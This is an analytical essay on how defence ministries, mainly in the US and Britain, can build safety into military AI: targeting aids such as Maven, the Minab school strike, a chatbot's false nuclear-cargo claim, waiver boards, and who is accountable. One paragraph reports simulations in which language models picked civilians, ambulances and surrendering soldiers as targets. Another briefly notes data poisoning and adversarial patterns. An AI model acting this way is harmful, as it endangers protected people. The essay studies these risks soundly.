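# How a military organisation can build safety into its AI programmes

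## What AI safety means in a defence service

AI safety in a defence service means keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm that nobody intended. The harms that matter most are civilian deaths, attacks on friendly troops, accidents such as collisions at sea, and escalation, where a conflict starts or widens because of an action no government chose. Armed forces have managed dangers like these for decades in aircraft, missiles and submarines. AI makes this harder because it fails in ways that safety methods built for hardware often miss.

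Most of the public evidence is American. The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which surveyed ten officials working on ten of the projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. More than 100,000 personnel use a single system, the Maven Smart System (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Over 1.3 million have used GenAI.mil, the department's service for chatbots and similar tools, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

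### Safety, ethics, security and effectiveness

*System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, starts from the everyday meaning of safety, freedom from harm, and then gives the narrower definition in the US military standard MIL-STD-882E: engineering and management work that reduces risk to an acceptable level within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost. This definition allows some risk to remain, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. A safety failure can also occur when a weapon works as designed, for example when a missile flies accurately to the wrong building. Weapons are designed to be dangerous, and *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) points out that their physical effects can cause unintended harm without any malfunction.

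The ethics of war concerns which uses of force are right, and the law of war concerns which are permitted. Someone might object on ethical grounds to a weapon that kills without human approval, even if it never made a mistake, and better engineering would not answer that objection. Whether the same weapon confuses an ambulance with an army truck in fog is a question for engineers and experienced operators.

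Security means keeping opponents from stealing, spying on or tampering with a system. It overlaps with safety when tampering could cause unintended deaths, but many safety failures involve no intruder.

Effectiveness, meaning whether a system achieves its mission, is the hardest of the three to separate from safety. A targeting tool that misidentifies vehicles is both unsafe and ineffective, so fixing that fault makes it safer and more effective. But a second check on every target takes minutes that a commander may not have, and an air-defence crew that waits too long may lose its own ship.

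### Three kinds of system

The term "military AI" covers very different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that critics should name the system they mean, because a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. Three types matter most for safety.

**Decision aids** sort information and recommend actions to people who then decide. Maven is the main current example. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that fuses data, identifies priority targets and helps to choose weapons for them. The US military relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

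The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* recounts that an analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checking. Some staff at US Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility.

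Much of this account rests on officials who described an internal inquiry to Bloomberg, and the department has not published the inquiry itself. No public evidence shows that software chose the school on its own, and the sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. For safety purposes, that dispute matters less than it might seem to. The database, the software and the staff who trusted it worked as one arrangement, and the error passed through all of it. (A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That is a legal finding, and it would leave open the safety question of why nobody corrected the record.)

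Decision aids can also cause friendly fire. In Iraq in 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. According to *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a report for the US Navy, the operator approved without checking the other information available to him.

**Autonomous weapons** can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot. The Aegis combat system on US warships has such a mode, Auto Special, for threats that arrive too fast for a crew to approve every launch. Autonomy does not require AI, and Aegis predates modern machine learning, but AI allows autonomous functions in messier settings than the sky around a warship. Lewis inferred the likely failures from past incidents involving human shooters. In friendly-fire cases, someone in the force usually knew that the target was friendly, but the information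 never reached the shooter. In civilian casualty cases, people walked into the target area at the last minute, or the shooter misread what they were doing. A machine cut off from the same information would make the same mistakes. Even without firing, an unmanned vessel that strays across a border could cause escalation, because it may look like a deliberate provocation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that some uses of automation also shorten the time leaders have to find out that an apparent provocation was a mistake.

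**General-purpose language models**, the technology behind chatbots, produce text on almost any request, so no single task defines what they are for or what a tester should check. In spring 2026 an analyst with a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were ready when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation. This account, from The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, relies on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. If it is accurate, a chatbot's error nearly caused a confrontation between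 two nuclear powers.

The categories overlap in practice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven during the Iran campaign. The startup Vals AI has tested how such models choose targets on their own. In its simulations they often chose civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and in one scenario Claude Opus 5.5 selected the Minab school 70% of the time, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika in *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* ("Neural networks have learned to choose targets for killing"). Simulated results may not carry over to deployment, but they are a reason not to assume that a model good at general work will be safe at choosing targets.

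### The life of a system and who decides

Military equipment passes through a sequence of decisions, and each one belongs to somebody. The central figure for much of the sequence is the programme manager, the official who must deliver the system on time and within budget. The most important single decision is risk acceptance: a named official formally agrees to field the system despite its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Titles differ between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

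| Stage | What someone must decide | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the system must do, in what conditions, and which harms it must avoid | The service's requirements staff, on behalf of users |
| Contract | Which supplier to hire, and what data, test access and support to demand | The programme manager and a contracting officer |
| Development | Which data and model to use, and which faults to fix first | The supplier's engineers, under the programme manager |
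| Testing | Whether the system meets its specification, and whether it works for typical users in realistic conditions | The programme on the first point; a separate test organisation reports on the second |
| Approval | Whether to field the system despite its residual risk | A senior acquisition official and the official who accepts the risk |
| Use | Where to use the system, in which mode and under what supervision | The operational commander |
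| Update | Whether a change needs fresh testing and approval | The programme manager, often on the supplier's advice |
| Retirement | When to withdraw the system and what must replace it | The service that owns it |

In the United States, MIL-STD-882E covers hardware and software from design to disposal, and a separate Department of Defense instruction sets out who may accept risk, as EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* explains. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2023) sets safety duties throughout a capability's life for users and for senior responsible owners, the officials accountable for programmes. The ministry followed it with a directive on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). One section of it allows for different digital systems needing different life cycles, according to *Principles into Practice*, a guidance tool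 produced with the ministry's research laboratory.

That flexibility is necessary because a chatbot doesn't fit the table well. A department can buy a licence for general office work, and an analyst can use the tool on a ship's manifest that afternoon. Probably no one wrote a requirement for that task or tested the tool on it. In effect, the analyst alone approved that use, perhaps without realising it.

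### Why AI strains arrangements made for hardware

The sequence works well for a pump or a radar, whose behaviour follows from a design that engineers can inspect. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a tank from a tractor, so nobody can check that rule for errors, and the system performs poorly where the data has gaps. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain and then used in the jungle. They criticise the Technology Readiness Levels, which defence buyers use to judge maturity on a scale from 1 (the basic principle has been observed) to 9 (the system has been proven in operations). A model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.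 The scale also leaves out data quality and whether users trust the tool too much or too little.

Every machine has an operating envelope, the conditions in which engineers designed and tested it to work. For AI, the limits of that envelope are hard to find, and performance can drop sharply beyond them. According to 2024 department data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current version may do much better, but AI systems in general have this problem. Civilian engineers often respond by making a machine stop when it leaves its envelope. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) notes that defence systems may have to keep operating, since stopping mid-fight can itself get people killed.

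A supplier may retrain a model several times a year, whereas a ship's engine in its tenth year is much the same as when the navy accepted it. Each retraining can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways, so strictly speaking an approval applies to only one version. Even without retraining, a model's performance can drift because the surroundings or the enemy's equipment have changed since it was trained.

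Suppliers also tend to know more than the buyer. Lewis found that in 2010 the five largest US technology companies spent six times as much on research as the US government spent on networking and information technology research. By 2018 they spent fifteen times as much. Armed forces have long depended on contractors, but they used to employ more people who could check the contractors' work. With AI, the buyer may not know which questions to ask. The misunderstanding before Minab over who would catch stale data suggests how that can go wrong.

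Finally, an opponent is trying to make the system fail. Road engineers can work out a failure rate from how often fog occurs, but an enemy who learns that a tool does badly in fog will move in fog. An average from testing can therefore be far too optimistic. Simple methods are enough. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. An opponent could also corrupt the training data, or place small patterns on an object that cause a vision model to misread it.

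### Lewis's 2019 plan for the US Navy

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, set out many of these concerns in 2019, before language models were in wide military use. He complained that safety had become "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The Defense Department's AI strategy named ethics and safety together as one of four lines of effort. An advisory board was drafting ethical principles and the department's new AI centre wanted to hire ethicists, but the department had taken no comparable institutional steps on safety. Yet Lewis found that civilian deaths, friendly fire and accidental escalation were among the main worries in public comments sent to the board. He thought those worries needed technical and operational experts, whom an ethics panel would not supply.

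Later events partly support his view. A 2021 department memo did call for verification and real-time monitoring of AI, which are safety measures. But it listed them among tenets that grew out of the earlier ethical principles, and the official who directed the Government Accountability Office review told KJZZ that the memo lacks the force of a department instruction.

Lewis's proposals were about organisation more than technology:

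- **A leadership board** would examine what AI could do for the Navy, with what risks, and challenge assumptions about future war. His model was the Hogaboom Board, which the US Marine Corps convened in 1956 to rethink its organisation for the atomic age.
- **A named point of responsibility** would make sure that someone identified, assessed and dealt with safety risks, which otherwise fall between technical and operational staffs.
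- **Regular experiments** would try out ways of using AI before the equipment was ready. The German army rehearsed tank tactics with ordinary vehicles, and the Marines formed a squadron to work out helicopter tactics before they had a single helicopter.
- **Concept development** would turn the results into ways of operating. For a system that guards a port, this might mean moving sensors outward to leave time for a warning before anyone fires.
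- **Rigorous assessment** would measure what worked and why, in place of a pass or fail from observers.
- **Work with industry and academia** would address the general weaknesses of the technology: bias, unpredictability, and exposure to tampering.

Lewis argues entirely from historical cases and did not test any of the measures. Nearly all the cases are successes chosen after the fact, so we cannot tell from them how many services convened boards and ran experiments without success. Most concern winning battles with tanks, carriers and helicopters, and only one, about special forces in Afghanistan, includes fewer civilian casualties as an outcome. The cases make it plausible that a service that experiments early will learn faster, but they are much weaker evidence that it will be safer.

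Lewis's premise that the Navy would use narrow AI, built for specific problems, is also out of date. He sorted its applications into autonomous functions, decision aids and optimisation tasks such as predicting maintenance. A chatbot that any analyst can use for any question fits none of these categories. More importantly, Lewis wanted someone in the Navy to answer for AI safety but did not propose giving that person the authority to stop a programme.

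## Deciding how much safety to trade for speed

Only the top leadership can decide how much risk the service will run to field AI sooner. This decision comes first because it settles which later checks officials can waive, and who can waive them. Whether anyone can stop a programme therefore depends on it. A test requirement has little effect if a programme manager can avoid it by claiming urgency. A safety official who refuses to sign will probably lose the argument if the minister has already ruled that delay is the greater danger. In 2026 the United States openly chose speed, and Britain made a narrower version of the same choice.

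### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, is the plainest official statement of the case for speed. Hegseth described military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. He wrote that "speed wins" in a race, so the department should treat the time it takes to learn and adopt as decisive. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the term, but by "imperfect alignment" he seems to have meant any shortfall in how well a model behaves.

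Several orders followed from this judgement. Staff must approach questions of risk "as if we were at war". Seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for battle management, each got a single accountable leader and six months to show users a first result. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central office for data and AI, ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. (Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the department renamed the office in November without changing its mission.) Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission, and Hegseth set no matching measure of errors or accidents.

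The US Navy repeated the sentence about imperfect alignment in its own strategy, announced in July 2026, and gave a fuller reason for haste. It argued that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy" (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*). The Navy plans to collect data from sensors and weapons, move it to where engineers can use it, and turn it into new software or tactics. Results from the field then start the next round. Its main measure is the average time from capturing data to producing an effect in battle. If one navy takes ten days per round and its enemy takes thirty, the faster one gets nine chances to adapt in three months and the slower one three. A navy would use some of those chances to fix faults, so a fast cycle can also make systems safer.

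The best reason to accept Hegseth's conclusion is probably that delay gets people killed, but his memorandum doesn't make that argument. The Navy came closer when Acting Secretary Hung Cao wrote in its strategy's foreword that US naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies this year, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to 'out-learn and out-fight'*. A crew that gets a better warning tool in March instead of September is safer for those six months. Some of the time savings are also large. One Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

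The delays Hegseth complained about are real, as some of his critics acknowledge. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in War on the Rocks, called the removal of the department's self-imposed barriers long overdue. They reported that certifying one system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, said in the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026) that the length of cyber task an AI system can complete alone doubles every four or five months. At that rate, it could double two to four times while a system waits for one approval.

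### How the Barrier Removal Board works

Hegseth's main instrument for removing delay is the Barrier Removal Board. His memorandum gives it a single sentence, and a speech he made the same month adds a little more. The process appears to run like this:

1. A requirement holds up an AI project. Hegseth named the usual sources: data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring.
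2. The problem reaches the board, which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering convenes every month.
3. The board establishes where the requirement came from. It can waive a rule that the department imposed on itself, but it cannot waive a statute.
4. If the board cannot clear the obstacle, it passes the matter to the deputy secretary. The deputy cannot set a statute aside either, but can order officials to move faster, find them more staff or ask Congress to change the law.

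The board can waive department rules but not statutes, and many safety requirements are department rules. They include MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, and the instruction on who may accept risk. As the memorandum is worded, the board could therefore waive the rule that decides who must sign off on a dangerous system. It cannot waive Congress's requirement that major weapon programmes undergo operational testing before full production. But many AI tools are too small, or too much like office software, for such a statute to cover them, so they depend almost entirely on rules the board can waive.

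The memorandum also leaves out most of what would make a waiver safe. It sets no standard of evidence or expiry date, and it does not require records. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out to Kirkland (2026, in *Professor*) that it does not mention compensating controls, the substitute safeguards that normally accompany a waiver. The department does not seem to have published a list of what the board has waived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has dropped useless paperwork or important tests.

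A further weakness is that nobody in the process has the job of arguing that a requirement should stay. The under secretary who convenes the board and the deputy secretary who hears escalated cases both receive the monthly progress reports on the pace-setting projects, and both have reason to want those projects to move quickly. Hegseth also announced in his speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Tests normally exist to find operational risks, but an official who asks for more testing now has to answer the objection that it adds to them.

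The board was meant to speed up projects, but it has not obviously done so. War on the Rocks reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status. Kane and Chaudhry blamed shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluation staff, which waivers can't fix. The missed deadline suggests that rules caused only part of the delay, but it doesn't prove that the approach failed, since the projects might have been even later without the board.

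### Britain's narrower exemption

Britain exempted one unit, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, from some controls instead of creating a body that can waive rules across the ministry. The government launched the taskforce in June 2026 and allocated it £100 million, according to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The taskforce reports directly to Knighton, and its early work includes processing intelligence quickly and using AI in military planning.

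The UK government's launch announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, says the taskforce will have exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" but will still work within "strict policies and assurance processes". Assurance means gathering evidence about how far a system can be relied on. Whether both statements can be true depends on which controls are exempted, and the announcement does not list them. An exemption from a spending threshold would have little effect on safety, but an exemption from a review meeting might matter a lot if that meeting is where safety staff first see a design.

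The British arrangement looks easier to contain because auditors know which projects have special treatment and a bad decision affects only one unit's work. The American board can alter the rules for any AI project in a department of about three million people. Special treatment can still spread under the British model if other units hand their projects to the taskforce to escape ordinary controls. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues more broadly that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt.

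### The case for stronger checks

Tillipman's main objection in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) is that the leadership reverses the burden of proof when it calls safeguards "blockers". Ordinarily a safeguard applies unless somebody justifies an exception. After that, the person who wants the safeguard has to justify it, and officials bargain over governance as an exception, often while the tool is already in use. The paper makes this point mainly about contracts, where the memorandum makes "any lawful use" the standard term, but it applies at least as well to testing. An engineer who asks for three more weeks of testing usually cannot show that the tool is dangerous, because he needs the test to find out.

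Tillipman's argument is about incentives. She made it within weeks of the memorandum and did not identify a waiver that led to an accident. The old safeguards' flaws also weaken her argument, since a security process that takes 18 months does not work well for software that changes every few weeks. Still, she is right that the department removed a default without saying what replaces it. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 had a similar gap. According to War on the Rocks, it made assurance one of four pillars of policy but did not assign the work to an office or direct funding for it.

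Kane and Chaudhry's own objection to haste is that a service gains nothing from fielding a model early if nobody has mapped how it fails, because operators learn to distrust it and work around it. They offer no usage figures to support this, and most of the incidents described earlier suggest that people trust these systems too much. Both the analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship and the Patriot operator in 2003 made that mistake.

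Overreliance on an AI tool and refusal to use it could both come from not knowing where the tool fails. Users who lack that knowledge have no good basis for deciding when to rely on the tool, so some rely on it everywhere until it fails badly, and then nobody will use it. In *Future Tech*, a collection from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), John Babick describes the practical problem from the viewpoint of a destroyer's second-in-command, who wants sailors to trust onboard AI enough to use it but still think for themselves. Testing helps with both if the crew gets the results in a form they can use.

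### When delay costs more than error

Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment can be true of one system and false of another. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a warning tool would save two lives a month, and its errors would cost one life every two months. Three months of testing would halve the errors. (These numbers are invented, and they count sailors and civilians equally.)

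| Test length | Time until replacement | Net lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by fixing errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 years | 4.5 | 8.3 | Test first |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4.5 | 0.8 | Field now |
| 1 week, same fixes | 6 months | 0.4 | 1.4 | Test first |

The second row supports Hegseth. If suppliers replace models every few months, the delay from a long test of each version can do more harm than the test prevents. But the third row shows that a much faster test would be better than no test, if it finds most of the same faults. A service that wants speed therefore has a strong reason to pay for test ranges, data and staff before it needs them.

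The phrase "as if we were at war" also makes a large difference to the calculation. In peacetime a warning tool saves few lives, so a delay mainly means less practice and feedback. Treating peacetime as war counts every delay as if it did wartime harm. The best argument for doing so is that wars start without much notice, and a navy that waits for perfect tools may have to fight without them. That is a good reason to use tools in exercises early, but a weaker reason to let them influence real attacks early.

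Averages also leave out rare disasters. A tool might save lives almost every month and then help start a war between nuclear powers. No plausible saving in planning time would make up for that, so leaders should treat escalation separately from ordinary accidents.

### Whether safety and effectiveness rise together

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), who advocate rapid adoption, call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". Both are former Defense Department officials, and Plumb ran the CDAO. They cite a command-and-control programme in which operators worked directly with engineers. It had a minimum working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later, with human oversight in place. This shows that a project can keep some safeguards and still move fast. It does not show that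 the safeguards made the programme better, because they give no accident or error figures.

Lewis's 2019 plan for the US Navy reports that US special operations forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties while becoming more effective at their missions. This makes sense, because a raid on the wrong house endangers a family, misses the person the force came for and may warn him to leave. Better information about who is inside makes all three less likely.

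Checking the claim would require records of each operation from before and after the forces changed their methods, showing whether they found their target, how many civilians they harmed and how many of their own people they lost. No such public dataset seems to exist. Without one, it is hard to separate the effects of the new methods from those of other wartime changes, including changes in troop numbers, intelligence support and the rules on using force.

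Special forces raids can refute the claim that protecting civilians always weakens a force, but one case does not show how often civilian protection and military strength go together. Raids are also an unusually favourable case, because the raiders are highly trained and can often postpone a raid if the information looks doubtful. A ship's crew cannot postpone its decision when a missile is coming towards it.

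Leaders should treat safety work done before a fight differently from checks made during one. Testing a model or cleaning a target database takes months of staff time, but it doesn't slow a commander in battle and may save him time. Correcting the Minab school's record in 2019 would not have slowed any strikes in 2026. A second look at every target does take time during the fight, so leaders should be much more willing to relax that check in an emergency than to skip the preparation.

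### The pace of targeting in the Iran campaign

The Iran campaign shows how fast AI-assisted targeting already is. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise the first day's roughly 1,000 targets, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Defense Department figures. Project Maven has since reported a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day, and intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

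These figures measure different things. Five thousand is well over a third of the strikes in the whole campaign, so it probably counts targets that the system processed, most of which nobody attacked that day. Even so, they allow a rough estimate of the human work involved. Suppose that one analyst needs ten minutes to check a target, including the age of the information behind it:

| Pace | Average time per target | Analysts needed for ten-minute checks |
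|---|---|---|
| Campaign average, 342 strikes a day | About 4 minutes | 5, each working 12 hours |
| First day, 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | 14, each working 12 hours |
| Maven's reported pace, 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 70, each working 12 hours |
| Stated goal, 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 167, all working at once |

Analysts can work in parallel, so a ten-minute check need not put ten minutes between strikes. At the pace of the first day, checking every target seems limited more by staffing than by time. Fourteen analysts is a small number for a major headquarters, though they would need the right training and access to current imagery. At 1,000 decisions an hour, checking each one properly would take a very different organisation, without which human approval would become a formality.

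Errors also grow with volume. At an illustrative error rate of one target in a hundred, the first day's list would contain ten mistakes and a list of 5,000 would contain fifty. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, so nobody outside the programme can say how often it is wrong now. The pace may also have protected people, for example by allowing launchers to be destroyed before they fired, and a fair account would include those lives. But leaders who set goals for speed without measuring the error rate cannot know whether the extra speed is worth the mistakes.

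### Putting the choice in writing

The leadership can start by writing down its risk appetite: how much risk it will accept, for which uses and in which circumstances. A slogan about speed leaves each programme manager to guess, and most will guess in favour of their deadline. The statement should be short enough for a commander to use, and it should separate uses that have little in common. One version might look like this:

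| Use | Normal rule | What war may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Field new models quickly after a security check | Little needs to change | Staff do not use the tool for intelligence or targeting |
| Intelligence and planning | Test each version on the actual task | Shorter tests for a narrower use | A person checks the original sources |
| Recommending targets | Test in realistic conditions; a second analyst checks each target | One analyst may clear a target that is firing on the force | Someone checks the age of the record and the list of protected sites |
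| Firing without approval for each shot | Full testing and senior approval for a defined area | A commander may widen the area | The crew can switch the system off |

Staff need to agree the column on war in peacetime, when they have time to argue and to try the rules out. The US Navy's strategy calls for an AI War Council that will "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to data sharing, classification and authority to deploy AI, DefenseScoop reported. The deadline is the first quarter of fiscal year 2027, which ends this month. In principle this is safer than improvising once a war has started, but how much safer depends on who declares that the wartime rules apply, which systems they cover and when they lapse. Hegseth's instruction to behave as if at war has no trigger and no end. The council could also agree some tighter rules in advance, such as withdrawing a tool automatically once the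 enemy learns how to fool it.

The U.S. Navy aims to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level" (*Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). Junior commanders often know local conditions best, but the Navy doesn't expect to double its number of qualified data and AI engineers until late in fiscal year 2029. Until then, many of the people making these decisions will have no specialist to ask. A sensible interim rule would let them restrict or stop a system on their own authority, but require them to get approval from a higher command to use it more freely.

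Waivers should be recorded, limited in time and signed by someone accountable for the result. The Defense Department has already created a roughly similar conditional exemption for a different purpose. After Hegseth banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over limits on their use, the department's chief information officer allowed exemptions for critical missions with no viable alternative. Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reported that any unit seeking one must submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan for approval. The Barrier Removal Board could require the same of a programme that wants to skip a safety test.

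A good waiver would fit on one page. For a tool that recommends targets at sea, it might excuse the programme from the last four weeks of testing for 60 days. It would name the hazard those weeks were meant to examine, perhaps confusion between fishing boats and patrol boats in poor light, and require a second analyst to check every small vessel in the meantime. It would lapse early if the supplier changed the model. Renewal would need fresh evidence and a new signature, since otherwise a 60-day waiver could easily last two years. The service should also track how many waivers it grants for each requirement. If programme teams keep asking to skip the same test, either the test is not worth the time and money and the service should drop it for everyone, or the service has too few testers and should hire more.

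## Naming who is responsible for AI safety

Waivers, test results, fielding decisions and software updates all need a signature, and the leadership has to decide who signs each one. In 2019 Lewis asked the US Navy for a named point of responsibility. Since then the United States, Britain and Australia have each assigned responsibility for AI in a different way.

Dozens of people may do safety work on one system. The accountable person is the one who makes a particular decision and must explain it if the result is bad. A defence ministry can assign that job in three main ways, and can mix them:

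- A central office covers the whole ministry. It can gather scarce specialists in one place, write one set of rules, and warn the navy when a model that both services use has failed in the army. But a few people at headquarters can't follow hundreds of projects, and they usually have no authority over the people who run them.
- A senior officer in each service or agency knows its equipment and has the rank to get a commander's attention. But senior officers are busy, few are AI specialists, and each may read the same rule differently.
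- Existing engineers, programme managers and commanders take on AI safety as an added duty. They already have authority over the equipment, so the ministry adds no new layer. The danger is that AI safety becomes one more item on a long list, often for someone with a deadline and little knowledge of AI.

### The American central office

The US Defense Department relies most on a central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It formed the CDAO from four existing organisations, made it responsible for AI policy across the department, and placed it directly under the deputy secretary. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office in October 2026, reports that the CDAO writes guidance and the services and defence agencies carry it out. Each service and agency has a lead for "Responsible AI", the department's name for its efforts to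 make AI safe, trustworthy and lawful.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had two conflicting tasks. Officials told GAO that it was supposed to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy barriers. In February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI, and the division had filled three of its ten posts. A team that small can publish guidance and answer questions, but it can't examine individual systems.

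A working council was meant to bring together people from across the department to solve shared problems. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council now meets again, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

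In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. A defence official told MeriTalk that the move would create a "powerful innovation engine" and add no layers of review. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reported that in January 2026 Hegseth made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and disbanded three coordinating bodies. There is a reasonable case for this, because one leader over research, AI and test resources can settle disputes in a day that might take committees months. The drawback for safety is that the CDAO's head no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. Michael also convenes the Barrier Removal Board, so he now oversees both the office that writes guidance on responsible AI and the board that can waive department rules.

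GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the department define the AI roles of the services and its other organisations. The CDAO received its charter in November 2024, and a second document was due to set out the detailed roles. Officials then had to revise the charter because of the move under Michael. They now expect to finish both documents by April 2027, five years after the recommendation. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department has plenty of senior officials but is often unclear about who is responsible for what.

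After renaming the CDAO in November 2026, the department redesigned the office's website, which now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme, and that an anonymous source said the previous director had left the post. Somebody inside the department presumably knows who the director is, but an officer in another command who finds a fault in Maven also needs the name, as does the supplier. Security may be a reason to keep names private, but it is a weaker reason to stop publishing a list of posts.

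A job can also change while its title stays the same. GAO noted that Hegseth's January strategy tied Responsible AI to models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A Responsible AI lead who took the post in 2022 to put ethical principles into practice may now be expected to remove suppliers' restrictions. A service should therefore write down which decisions each person is responsible for, rather than rely on job titles.

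### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI requires each of the ministry's major budget-holding organisations, such as the Army or the procurement agency, to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The head of the organisation delegates authority to the officer and must make sure that the officer is competent and has adequate resources. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the officers' work, lists 17 bodies with a RAISO. These include the three armed services, the Hydrographic Office, which makes sea charts, and the company that builds Britain's nuclear warheads.

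The officer's main duties are these:

1. The RAISO creates the roles that the organisation needs for responsible AI and defines what each person must do and know. The ministry sets no standard template, because its police force and its submarine agency use AI differently.
2. Every AI project must identify its RAISO. The senior responsible owner of a medium- or high-risk project must tell the RAISO about it, and the RAISO must have some way of catching risks from the rest.
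3. When a team trades an ethical risk against military effectiveness, the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages that risk.
4. Before the organisation uses foreign AI, the RAISO must be satisfied, through a delegate if necessary, that it meets British policy.
5. Once a year, the organisation sends a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. Evidence that an auditor can check must support the statement.
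6. When a system moves to another organisation, the RAISO who is giving it up must ensure that the new owner has people accountable for it. The RAISO who receives it must understand and accept the risk of using it.

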